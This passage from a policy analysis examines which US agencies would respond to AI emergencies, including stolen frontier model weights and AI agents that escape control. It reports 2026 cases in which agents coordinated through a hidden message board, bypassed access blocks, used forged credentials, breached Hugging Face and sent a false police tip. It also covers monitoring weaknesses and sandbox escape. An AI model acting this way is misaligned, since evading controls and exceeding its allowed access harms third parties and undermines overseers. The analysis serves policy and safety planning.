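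These are sensible changes, but none creates a lead agency for an AI emergency. The passage is mainly about AI systems failing inside services that people depend on, such as a hospital whose diagnostic model stops working. It fits less well if an AI agent attacks the hospital from somebody else's server, because the failed system then belongs to neither the hospital nor the government. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) called the Action Plan a high-level blueprint that left "gaps in coverage and open questions around implementation and authorities". CNAS wanted contingency plans for specific AI scenarios and stronger links among the agencies that would have to respond together.

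Ten months after the Action Plan, NIST was still at an early stage. Raunak and Cihon opened the May 2026 workshop by showing NIST's standard cycle for handling cyber incidents. They asked whether existing guidance was enough and whether AI incidents were "any different". They proposed separate guidance for attacks on AI and for harm caused by its misuse or malfunction, and asked participants whether any other guidance was needed.

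Their working definition of a misuse or malfunction incident covers only incidents in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "caused harm". An agent that has escaped but not yet caused harm would fall outside it, although that is when responders could most easily stop the agent. The October guidance on control incidents includes near-misses, but it does not divide the work among federal agencies.

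### The three scenarios under these plans

In scenario A, the Cyber Response Group would have to agree that the theft of the weights rated at least level 3, which seems likely if a foreign state had taken a highly capable model. The usual three agencies would then lead, but the developer would run its own recovery because federal agencies generally stay out of a private victim's internal response.

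The cyber plan aims to contain an intrusion, remove the intruder and restore the system. That works for the developer's network but does nothing about the copy abroad. The intelligence lead could try to establish what the thief is doing with the model, but neither PPD-41 nor the draft gives a role to the agencies that test models and would know what the stolen one can do. The group might also dissolve too soon, because it ends when the remaining work no longer needs more than one agency or the enhanced procedures. That could happen within weeks, while a stolen model could stay dangerous for a year or more.

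The plans work best for scenario B, the biological attack. State and local health officials would probably respond first, and federal help could follow under HSPD-5 and the biological annex. The FBI would also be involved early, because FEMA's operational plan treats suspected terrorism as terrorism until the attorney general decides otherwise.

If attackers used a model to shut down part of the power grid, two plans would apply at once. A Cyber Unified Coordination Group would deal with the compromised control systems, and a separate group could handle the blackout under the National Response Framework. The Obama administration directed the cyber group to combine in such cases with whoever was managing the physical effects. The Energy Department would lead any federal effort to restore power, and FEMA would lead disaster support for the people affected.

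Nobody in this arrangement has clear responsibility for the model. The FBI could ask the developer for the attackers' account records as part of its investigation. But someone would also need to check whether other customers were attempting the same attack, and decide whether the developer should withdraw the model while engineers fixed its safeguards. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses rely on could also do considerable harm. The developer would be left to make this hard decision during a crisis, and neither set of plans specifies which agency should advise it.

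Who leads in Scenario C depends heavily on how the agent behaves. If it breaks into computers, the same three agencies lead once the incident is significant. If it uses only servers and accounts it may lawfully use, the fallback would be HSPD-5, under which the Homeland Security Secretary would coordinate once several agencies were involved and someone had concluded that the incident was an emergency.

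Under CISA's draft, the leads would decide together when to delete the agent's copies, within priorities set by the coordination group, and the White House committee would resolve any dispute. That process is reasonable for a slow-moving hack, but it could take hours that responders to a self-copying agent do not have.

The cyber plan also has no natural place for the developer. It mostly divides those outside government into victims who need help, companies that can assist and "threat actors" whom investigators should identify and disrupt. The developer of an escaped agent could be a victim, a source of technical help and a suspect at once. Its lawyers might advise it to say very little to the FBI when CISA most needs information from its engineers.

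### The case for relying on the existing plans

There is a good case that none of this calls for an AI-specific plan. All-hazards plans deal mainly with effects, and the effects of an AI emergency may be ordinary. A slide presentation on an earlier version of the power outage plan, also titled *Power Outage Incident Annex*, described that version as "Cause Agnostic". Engineers restoring electricity to Phoenix need to know which equipment has failed, but they can usually start work without knowing whether the attacker was a person or a model.

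The system's designers also expected surprises. The Bush administration wanted a single approach to incidents "regardless of cause, size, or complexity", and FEMA's operational plan refers to "known and unknown threats". Officials cannot write an annex for every danger they can imagine, and a real emergency may differ from the one an annex describes. Most of what responders need in the first hours is the same for any emergency, including a contact list, a chain of reporting and practice at working together.

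There is some precedent for FEMA handling emergencies very different from floods and hurricanes. In April 1980 thousands of boats began bringing Cuban refugees to Florida, and the government gave FEMA, then about a year old, the job of setting up a federal processing centre. An AI emergency would need a lot of coordination and collaboration, and Deanne Criswell, a former FEMA administrator, has said that other agencies keep calling on FEMA in unusual incidents because it knows how to establish both.

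A separate AI plan could even make the first day of a response harder. Responders would have to decide whether AI was involved before they knew which plan to use, and in all three scenarios that could be the last fact they establish. If the FBI followed the cyber plan while Commerce followed an AI plan, they might spend time arguing about which of them should lead. The Action Plan avoids this problem by building AI into existing guidance.

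These arguments are persuasive about managing the effects of an emergency, and they may be nearly enough for scenario B. They are much less persuasive when the main job is to stop the cause. A hurricane plan can concentrate on victims because nobody can stop a hurricane. Responders might be able to shut down an escaped agent, but they would need specific knowledge and cooperation from particular companies. Scenario A is even harder for an all-hazards plan, because there are no effects to manage on the day of the theft.

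FEMA was able to improvise in 1980, but officials were still arguing about the legal basis afterwards. According to the Congressional Research Service, using disaster law for the refugees caused considerable controversy, and government auditors found the law unclear about catastrophes that were not natural. A plan that relies on FEMA to handle the unexpected also depends on the agency's condition at the time, and its future is now uncertain. President Trump has suggested dissolving it in its current form, and the council he appointed to review it recommended major changes to its assistance programmes in May 2026.

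The government has also made exceptions to the general approach before. It wrote PPD-41 because significant cyber incidents needed their own arrangements, which it kept connected to the National Response Framework. An AI annex could work the same way. It could keep the existing leads and assign the tasks they don't cover, such as assessing the model, contacting the developer and deciding whether to shut down copies of the model. It would not need a separate trigger, because responders could consult it as soon as they suspected AI was involved. FEMA reviews its operational plan every four years, and the next review is due in 2027.

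## Who would act if a frontier model were stolen?

The existing cyber plan names three agencies to lead the response if the theft of a frontier model is serious enough. But officials would first have to learn of the theft, which currently depends mainly on whether the developer chooses to tell them. Even then, the usual remedies for a data breach would do little to repair the loss.

### Why stolen weights are different

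After most data thefts, the victim can make the stolen data less useful, as when a bank cancels card numbers or a company resets passwords. A developer cannot cancel stolen model weights, and even if investigators seized the thief's servers, they could not be sure they had found every copy.

A stolen model would lack some of the developer's safeguards, such as the filters that screen users' requests and the staff who ban abusive customers, because these are separate from the weights. The weights do include the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but a skilled thief can undo it with further training.

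The harm may come months after the theft. A foreign state might spend the first weeks getting the model to run well, then quietly use it to look for software flaws or speed up its own AI research. But the thief's advantage will shrink as newer models overtake the stolen one.

In 2024, RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, an influential study of how to prevent such thefts. RAND's researchers identified 38 distinct ways an attacker might get at a model's weights and described five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. They thought protecting weights against the most capable states would take much more investment over several years.

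Developers may have improved their defences a lot since then, but outsiders cannot easily tell because developers have good reason not to publish the details.

### The first day: whom to tell

Suppose a developer's security staff find signs that somebody has copied the weights of an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities. The evidence is incomplete, and there may be an innocent explanation.

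At this point no agency knows about the suspected theft, so the company's executives decide how sure they need to be before they call one. They have reasons to wait, since a false alarm would be embarrassing, a real theft could frighten customers and investors, and the lawyers will want more facts. No agency is responsible for telling developers how strong a suspicion should be before they report it. A delay could give an insider time to leave the country, and investigators have a better chance of catching that person before then.

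The developer would naturally call the FBI's Cyber Division first, which handles computer-crime cases, according to Horizon Launchpad. It could also use CISA's online reporting form, which the agency revised on November 9, 2026. The form now includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. Those questions suit an ordinary breach, but responders to a model theft would also need to know what the model can do.

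Two other agencies might already know the developer. The NSA's AI Security Center may have helped protect the developer's data centres, and Commerce's testing centre, now called CAISSI, may have examined the developer's earlier models. A developer could reasonably call any of the four agencies, and might call only one.

PPD-41 requires the first agency that learns of a cyber incident to notify other relevant agencies. Under a 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), an agency that receives a report of a cyber incident must also pass it to CISA within 24 hours. But neither document specifies whether Commerce's model testers count as relevant, so someone at the FBI would have to think to notify them.

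A duty officer who has never heard of model weights might record a call about the theft as a routine case of stolen intellectual property. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues recommended that the government staff at least one hotline with people trained to recognise AI-related emergencies.

### What a developer has to report

CIRCIA comes closest to a general federal duty to report a theft, but its main requirement is not yet in force. That requirement would make covered companies report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours. CISA proposed a detailed rule in April 2024, then missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. The final version went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. It was still under review on November 10, when only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

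The 2024 proposal would probably cover the large AI developers. It applies to companies in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which include information technology but not AI, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Proposed Regulation on Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). A company in these sectors must report if it is too big to count as a small business or if it meets a criterion specific to its sector.

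The limit for a small business varies by industry, from 100 to 1,500 employees or from $2.5 million to $47 million in annual receipts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA*. The leading developers are far above these limits, but a start-up with a few dozen staff and a very capable model might not be.

A theft of weights would probably also count as a reportable incident. CISA's proposed rule covers any cyber incident that causes a substantial loss of confidentiality in a company's systems, according to Data Protection Report, a legal blog. But CISA may have changed the rule since 2024. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope, and the law firm Wiley wrote in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the final text was not public.

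CIRCIA gives a company 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it reasonably believes the incident has happened. That starting point suits a theft well, since confirmation might come days or weeks later, as CISA explained in its proposal. But 72 hours is still a long time. If our developer reached a reasonable belief on Tuesday evening, it could wait until Friday evening to file, by which time the first three days would be over.

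Publicly traded companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, have a separate duty to inform their investors. A rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires them to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The theft of a leading model would probably be material, but four business days is even longer than CIRCIA's limit. The disclosure is also public, so the thief would learn that the company had noticed.

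The attorney general can delay such a disclosure if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Companies request the delay through the FBI, which gives a listed developer a reason to call the FBI early. CIRCIA would not replace the investor rule or defence contractors' existing reporting duties, according to Fisher Phillips' *New Federal Cybersecurity Reporting Rules are on Their Way*. State law adds little. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* explains that California's reporting duty covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

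The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House in June, would require developers of designated models to report any theft of weights to the Commerce Secretary within seven days. They would also have to report attempted thefts that had a credible chance of success. The secretary would set a shorter deadline for cases with an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and could fine a company up to $2 million for each day of a violation.

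Moran's bill deals sensibly with the lawyers' worries. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, and agencies could not use it to bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. The developer could still be liable for the incident if the evidence came from elsewhere. However, the bill allows but does not require the Commerce Secretary to share reports with law enforcement and intelligence agencies, so a slow secretary could hold up the investigation.

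Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require incident reports from any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

### The second day: confirming the theft and finding the thief

By Wednesday the FBI is working with the developer's staff to find out whether the thief got a complete, usable copy. They may only be able to conclude that the thief probably did, because records can show that data left a server without showing what happened to it afterwards.

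The intelligence agencies would be partly responsible for finding the thief. The Director of National Intelligence could ask the NSA and CIA to look for signs that a foreign laboratory has the weights. If the evidence points to an employee, the case would probably go to the Justice Department's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section, which prosecutes economic espionage.

These groups need different amounts of proof. Intelligence analysts might be fairly confident by Wednesday night that a particular government was responsible, based on an intercepted message that no prosecutor could show a jury. CISA may not need to know who the thief is before it warns hospitals and power companies. No published plan specifies how sure the government should be before it acts on a suspected model theft, so officials would have to agree on a standard during the emergency.

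Someone also has to work out what the stolen model could do without its safeguards. The NSA or CAISI may have tested it, but a thief could take a model before either agency has seen it. The developer's researchers would then know the most, and their employer would have an interest in playing down the danger. No agency has a published duty to produce this assessment and share it with the others.

The government would struggle to bring in independent experts quickly enough. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by the Institute for Law & AI, names the theft of frontier weights as a crisis that would probably require outside specialists within days or weeks. It found that even the government's faster hiring methods routinely take three to six months, and that the highest security clearances can take more than a year. For the first 72 hours, then, responders would have to rely on people who already work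 for the government or the developer.

### The third day: choosing a response

On Thursday the government has to decide what to do, and the most useful quick step is probably to warn defenders. CISA could alert the operators of critical infrastructure, and the Treasury's clearinghouse could speed up the most important patches. Defenders would have a significant advantage because the developer still has its own copy of the model. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer could use it to look for those the thief is likely to find, and software companies could start fixing them first.

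A warning could alert the thief that the theft has been noticed, and perhaps reveal how. The FBI and the intelligence agencies might want to stay quiet for another week while CISA wants to warn people now. The White House committee that settles such disputes might choose well enough, provided its members understand what the model can do.

The government could also try to deny the thief computing power. A small team can use a model with fairly modest hardware, but running thousands of copies takes a lot of advanced chips. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, could tighten the supply of chips to the suspected thief, and American cloud companies could check whether the thief is renting their machines. If the thief were a major power with its own data centres, these steps would limit how widely it could use the model but would not stop it. Commerce's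 newer practice of restricting foreign access to a model would help little, because the thief would already have a copy.

The developer would have to decide whether to release the model as planned. Releasing it would give defenders the same abilities as the thief, but criminals would get them too. Holding it back might leave a hostile state as one of its few users. Officials could advise the company, but no agency has been publicly assigned to make this decision.

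There is also no official designated to track the stolen model after the first week. The FBI would keep investigating and the intelligence agencies would keep looking for the weights, but each would be doing its usual job. If the thief began using the model in earnest six months later, somebody would have to connect a series of unexplained attacks with a theft most of the government had stopped thinking about.

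### What prosecution and sanctions can do

The case of Linwei Ding gives some idea of how slowly the legal tools work. Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, took more than two thousand pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023, according to evidence at his trial. The documents described the chips, data centres and software that Google uses to train large models. He did not take model weights, so the case is not very close to scenario A, though it is one of the closest public examples.

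CyberInsider's *Former Google engineer convicted for leaking AI tech secrets to China* (2026) reported that the FBI investigated the engineer, Ding, and the Justice Department's counterintelligence section prosecuted him. Officers arrested Ding in March 2024, almost a year after the period described at trial. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

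In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts. These required proof that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, and Chhabria found the evidence insufficient, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He wrote that the trial had produced no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

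The theft convictions stood. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts.

The State Department then sanctioned five entities on October 19: Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology; MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had invested in it; and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the sanctions forbid Americans to invest in the five or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious" and promised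 unspecified countermeasures, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

The sanctions came about three and a half years after April 2023. A response to stolen weights could be faster, because the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act does not require the State Department to wait for a trial. The department first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian national and two companies over trade secrets stolen from an American firm (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026), so officials now have some practice with it. Even so, a ban on American investment would probably matter a good deal to a start-up but very little to a foreign intelligence service.

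Prosecution also often falls short when the thieves or those who benefit are abroad, as Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* (2026) observes. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026).

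Prosecutors have a better chance against an insider who is still in the United States, and the prospect of arrest may deter some employees. But a sentence of less than a year might not worry someone if a foreign government has offered them a fortune. Neither tool recovers the weights, so their main value is making the next theft less attractive.

### Why distillation is not theft of weights

American officials have complained much more publicly about distillation, another way of copying AI models. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

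In distillation, a company puts a huge number of questions to somebody else's model and trains its own model on the answers. The new model learns to imitate some of the original's abilities but may be weaker, and the original weights never leave the developer's servers. If the developer notices, it can prevent further copying by closing the accounts, but it can't prevent copying once somebody has the weights.

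Distillation is a common technique, and its legal status is also less clear than that of ordinary trade-secret theft, according to *USA* (2026), a report in the Polish newspaper Nasz Dziennik. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use when the purpose is to build a competitor. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard method, according to the November 2026 Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

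Distillation could be a serious long-term problem for American companies, but it leaves responders more time and more options than a theft of weights. Under the June memorandum, the NSA's AI Security Center helps prevent both. Handling them together makes sense for prevention, because the same developers need help with each, but an emergency plan should treat them separately.

Responders might later have trouble telling theft from distillation. Suppose that four months after the theft, a Chinese company releases a model that behaves very much like the stolen one. Commerce's testers, who have already evaluated foreign models such as DeepSeek V4, could compare the two. But if the American developer had released its model in the meantime, similar answers might come from distillation. To responsibly accuse anyone of stealing the weights, the government would also need the FBI's evidence about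 the original theft and probably intelligence from inside the Chinese company.

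## Who acts when an AI system escapes its developer's control?

When an AI agent breaks the limits its developer set, there may be no culprit to look for, unlike in a model theft, and the agent may already be inside someone else's computers. This happened several times in 2026. In the publicly known cases, the companies handled most of the response themselves, and no US agency appears to have taken charge.

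### The incidents of 2026

The best-documented case is the breach of Hugging Face. Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*, summarises the company's own timeline, which starts more than two months before the attack. On May 8, OpenAI gave a model in training with no internet access a task that needed files from the internet. It tried to get them another way and failed. Within a week, agents in different tests were leaving each other notes on an internal software service, which OpenAI later called a message board. By May 26, some agents had reached the public internet. An OpenAI team noticed the message board that month and blocked internet access.

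In late June, agents took over the internal service itself. A monitoring tool flagged the activity on June 27, but the run continued until the service failed on July 4. OpenAI then took the service offline, revoked the credentials and reported the flaw to the service's maker. It resumed testing on July 7, and its models then broke into Hugging Face and stole cloud credentials.

OpenAI has since promised that its systems will alert staff to a problem within 30 minutes and pause the work automatically if nobody resolves it. That rule might have stopped the June run a week earlier.

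The model mainly responsible was a research system that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few employees used it, and the company never meant to release it. The government's voluntary testing takes place before a developer shares a model with outside partners, so a model meant only for internal use might never reach the testers at the NSA or Commerce. If such a model escaped, responders might know only what the developer told them.

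OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach later in July. *EXPERT REACTION*, the Science Media Centre's collection of specialists' comments from the time, quoted a description of the breach as an "unprecedented incident". OpenAI published a full technical report on August 26 and let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigate independently.

Some critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on METR and Redwood Research, two small research groups, to test their models and respond to incidents, according to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. They ask why the companies don't use established incident-response firms. A serious escape would probably require both, because an incident-response firm knows how to trace an intruder through a network, while METR may better understand why an agent would start leaving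 notes for other agents.

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in early August asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena on August 24. Letters and subpoenas are useful for holding a company to account afterwards, but an attorney general has no network defenders to send if an agent is still spreading.

Another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website on June 18. It was researching public spending on medicines when it bypassed repeated access blocks and entered non-public parts of the Medicare statistics service, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page. Australian officials said it had opened non-public files and written files to an internal server.

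OpenAI waited a month after discovering this before it emailed the Australian government. Fischer and Presta report that the company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. In a real emergency, the government would need the incomplete findings even if the company understandably wanted to rule out errors first, because the agent could keep spreading in the meantime.

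Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. In such a test, the lab operates the agent but the developer knows the model, so each might reasonably expect the other to warn the victims.

In Anthropic's two best-known cases, a model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and in July a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Neither case involved breaking into anything. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government. It discovered the false tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the company for the delay.

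The State Department and the Philadelphia police were both victims here, and neither seems to have known that an AI had contacted them until Anthropic said so. An agent that submits a form or sends a message looks much like a member of the public, so the government may have no way to detect this sort of incident, however well it has organised its response.

### How long the warnings took

The table lists the dates. The Australian breach was public by September 23, when *Fortune* reported it, so OpenAI had probably discovered it by late August.

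| Case | Event | Developer noticed | Victim or government told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July, after testing resumed on July 7 | Earlier warning signs in May and on June 27 | EU's AI Office told; date unclear | July; full report on August 26 |
| OpenAI and the Medicare statistics service | June 18 | Probably by late August | A month after OpenAI noticed | By September 23 |
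| Gemini and three companies | Summer | Unclear | Unclear | Nearly two months later |
| Anthropic and the visa applications | May and August | Unclear | By October 9 | October |
| Anthropic and Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | October |

Slow detection and slow reporting are separate problems. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic took about two months to notice the tip but probably no more than two weeks to report it. A strict reporting deadline would hardly have helped, because such deadlines are normally counted from when the company discovers the incident. In the Australian case, a deadline could have led to a report weeks earlier.

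The known cases may be a small share of the total. Meta and other companies also reported escapes from their test environments over the summer. Johnson reports that many researchers at the frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred. The range is wide because monitoring was weak. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that the companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read.

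No public account describes a federal agency coordinating the response to any of these incidents. The FBI may have opened investigations without announcing them, and CISA may have advised some of the victims. But no agency publicly took responsibility for finding out whether the AI agents had done anything else, or whether another company's AI agents were doing the same thing.

That is partly because the incidents were small. Under the cyber plan, a break-in at one company with no wider effects would probably score 1 or 2 out of 5, too low to require a coordination group. Convening the FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies over 20 unfinished visa forms would be excessive. The stronger criticism is that the government had no routine way to notice that several companies had similar failures within a few months. An office that received every report could have warned the other companies in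 July, when OpenAI first disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

On October 9, the White House told developers to disclose such incidents, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Emil Michael is still designing the disclosure process. On October 14, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to require independent testing and federal safety standards. They also wanted agencies to test how well models can escape a sandbox, the sealed environment in which companies test them, according to Johnson (2026) in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. Both steps mainly concerned learning of escapes or preventing them, so they left open who would manage one.

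### Who must be told

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours, such as a police or public safety agency, but the law leaves the developer to decide which one.

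The law covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
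- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

This is why the cases of 2026 largely fell outside the law. Nobody is known to have died or been injured in any of them, and none came close to $1 billion in damage. The visa applications and the police tip may have deceived the people who received them, but the law covers deception of the model's developer.

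The Hugging Face breach comes closest to meeting the definition. OpenAI's agents got around its controls over a period of weeks, at one point using a forged credential. A lawyer could argue that this was a deceptive technique and that agents able to do it pose a greater catastrophic risk. But the agents left their notes where an OpenAI team could see them, and the state would have to show that the increase in risk was material. The breach therefore did not clearly meet the definition, and Fischer and Presta think no other breakout has either.

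Starting in 2027, the 72-hour reporting deadlines in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will help in a serious incident, because an agent could do a lot in the 12 extra days that California allows. But both laws share California's narrow definition of a reportable incident, so a repeat of the 2026 incidents would probably go unreported in those states too.

A narrow definition is reasonable because legislators wanted to hear about catastrophes, and if there really were thousands of escapes last summer, a small state office could not read a report on each. But small escapes are also the best source of early warning, and a report filed after an incident has killed someone serves more to request help than to warn. Hoefer notes that GovAI recommends covering near-misses as well and encouraging companies to report early and candidly. Requiring a short form for minor escapes and a full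 report only for serious ones would address much of the workload objection.

Federal law currently adds little, since CISA's rule under CIRCIA was still not final in November. The law responds to concerns raised by attacks such as SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). It requires the company that suffers an incident to report it. If an agent broke into a power company, the company would have to report the break-in, even if it had no idea that the intruder was an AI. The agent's developer might know exactly what had happened and still have no duty to report it, unless the agent had also compromised the developer's own systems.

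In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents took over one of OpenAI's internal services in late June, before they reached an outside company. If CISA's final rule covers AI developers, a takeover like this might count as a reportable incident. A report within 72 hours would have reached CISA before the attack on Hugging Face.

Mascellino reports that CISA has also added details from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques, to its reporting form. These would help describe how an agent got into a server, but would be much less useful for explaining why it tried, or for reporting an agent that filed a visa application without hacking anything.

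State data-breach laws don't fill the gap either, because they generally apply to exposures of personal information, and most of the reported agent attacks didn't expose any.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to report. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

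OpenAI may not have had to report the breach. The act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property, and the breach arguably did none of these. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Even so, the unclear duty seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI did report the breach and a regulator is now using its power to ask questions.

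A developer whose agent hacks an American company without hurting anyone may therefore have a clearer duty to tell Brussels than to tell Washington.

### What the October guidance asks developers to do

The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October is the government's most detailed advice on containing AI agents during tests. Its ten voluntary practices cover incidents from preparation to reporting. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say they may also apply to deployers, which presumably include businesses that use agents for ordinary work.

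Most of the detail is about preparation. Developers should give an agent only the access it needs, tell it clearly where its task ends, and send any internet traffic through a monitored gateway. They should limit communication between agents to intended channels, which might have prevented OpenAI's message board. They should pay particular attention to any route by which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. For scenario C this is probably the most important technical measure in the document, because an agent that cannot copy its weights remains on a machine the developer can switch off.

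The agencies advise developers to expect AI agents to frequently find and exploit security flaws. This is a sensible change from ordinary company security, where staff are not usually looking for ways around the rules. Developers should decide in advance how they will respond to particular scenarios, automate some of those responses and build ways to stop an agent quickly.

The advice on people and procedures is closer to emergency planning. Companies should run drills, set criteria for scoring the severity of an incident and bring in outside auditors. They should also give outsiders a way to report problems, so that a police department could ask whether a strange tip came from an AI. But the agencies have put off setting a common severity scale, so one company's level 3 may be another's level 5. An official who received reports from two companies at once would struggle to tell which was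 more urgent.

The second stage is detection. Developers should monitor for unexpected activity and make sure the monitors work. The agencies caution against relying solely on AI to watch other AI systems, which is roughly what Painter described to Congress as normal practice. Experts who spoke to CyberScoop favoured combining human oversight, technical controls and AI monitoring. A person could read every alert like the one on June 27, though probably not everything an agent does.

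During an incident, developers should collect evidence and shut the activity down, but these aims can conflict, as they would for the FBI and CISA in a larger emergency. If staff delete the servers at once, they may lose the only record of where the agent went. According to Hoefer, the agencies ask for tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of what the agents did. Logs the agent cannot alter would reduce the conflict, because staff could stop the agent immediately and study the records afterwards.

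Before restarting, a developer should verify and strengthen its containment. Executives should decide whether to restart themselves, once they know the risks. This practice could have mattered more than any other in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI resumed testing three days after taking the compromised service offline, and the attack on Hugging Face came afterwards. A longer pause might have revealed that the agents had other ways out, but it would have delayed OpenAI's research while competitors continued theirs.

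In the final stage, reporting, developers should coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. The ninth practice, "Notify Government", does not settle who is in charge. According to Hoefer, the guidance gives developers a way to report control incidents and near-misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. Those three agencies wrote the guidance, but none of them is the designated lead.

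NIST could use a report to improve its standards, the NSA to look for foreign involvement, and CISA to warn other potential victims. Of the three, CISA is the most natural one to call first in an emergency, because it is used to helping companies under attack and can reach the operators of critical infrastructure. The FBI leads investigations of significant cyber incidents but did not help write the guidance. A developer that followed the ninth practice carefully could therefore fail to notify the FBI, unless one of the other agencies passed the report on.

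The agencies also describe control incidents in slightly different ways. In the joint guidance, an incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. The NSA's press release (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". A lawyer might use the press release to argue that a company needn't report agents that took over its internal test server, since this might not seem to have had a real-world impact. The joint guidance is the better one to follow, because the Hugging Face attack began on such a server.

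In the same release, the NSA says it and the other agencies "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt the practices, but they attached no penalty for ignoring them. Auditors could still check a company against the advice, and a court might one day ask why a developer had ignored it. The advice will probably become more specific, because NIST, which held a workshop on managing incidents in May, still lists evidence collection and information sharing as areas for future work.

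### When the copies are on other people's computers

In the 2026 cases, the models seem to have kept running on machines their developers or testers controlled, even while they broke into other people's systems. Stopping them was therefore fairly simple once somebody decided to. Scenario C is harder because the model has copied its weights to outside servers.

Somani and colleagues studied detection, escalation and containment in this kind of emergency for RAND in 2025. They found that governments and companies had no common framework for detection and did not agree on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs. Current detection methods depend on tests before release and the developer's own monitoring, with little outside checking. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use.

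None of those methods would find a copy that had already left. The developer could check its network records for a large outgoing transfer, since a frontier model's weights take up a lot of space. After that, other companies would have the best evidence. A cloud provider might notice a new customer renting expensive machines with stolen payment details, and a hacked business might notice an intruder that worked all night without a break. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments improve information sharing and track computing resources. No US agency has a published duty to put such clues together for an escaped model, although CISA and the FBI would see some of them in their ordinary work.

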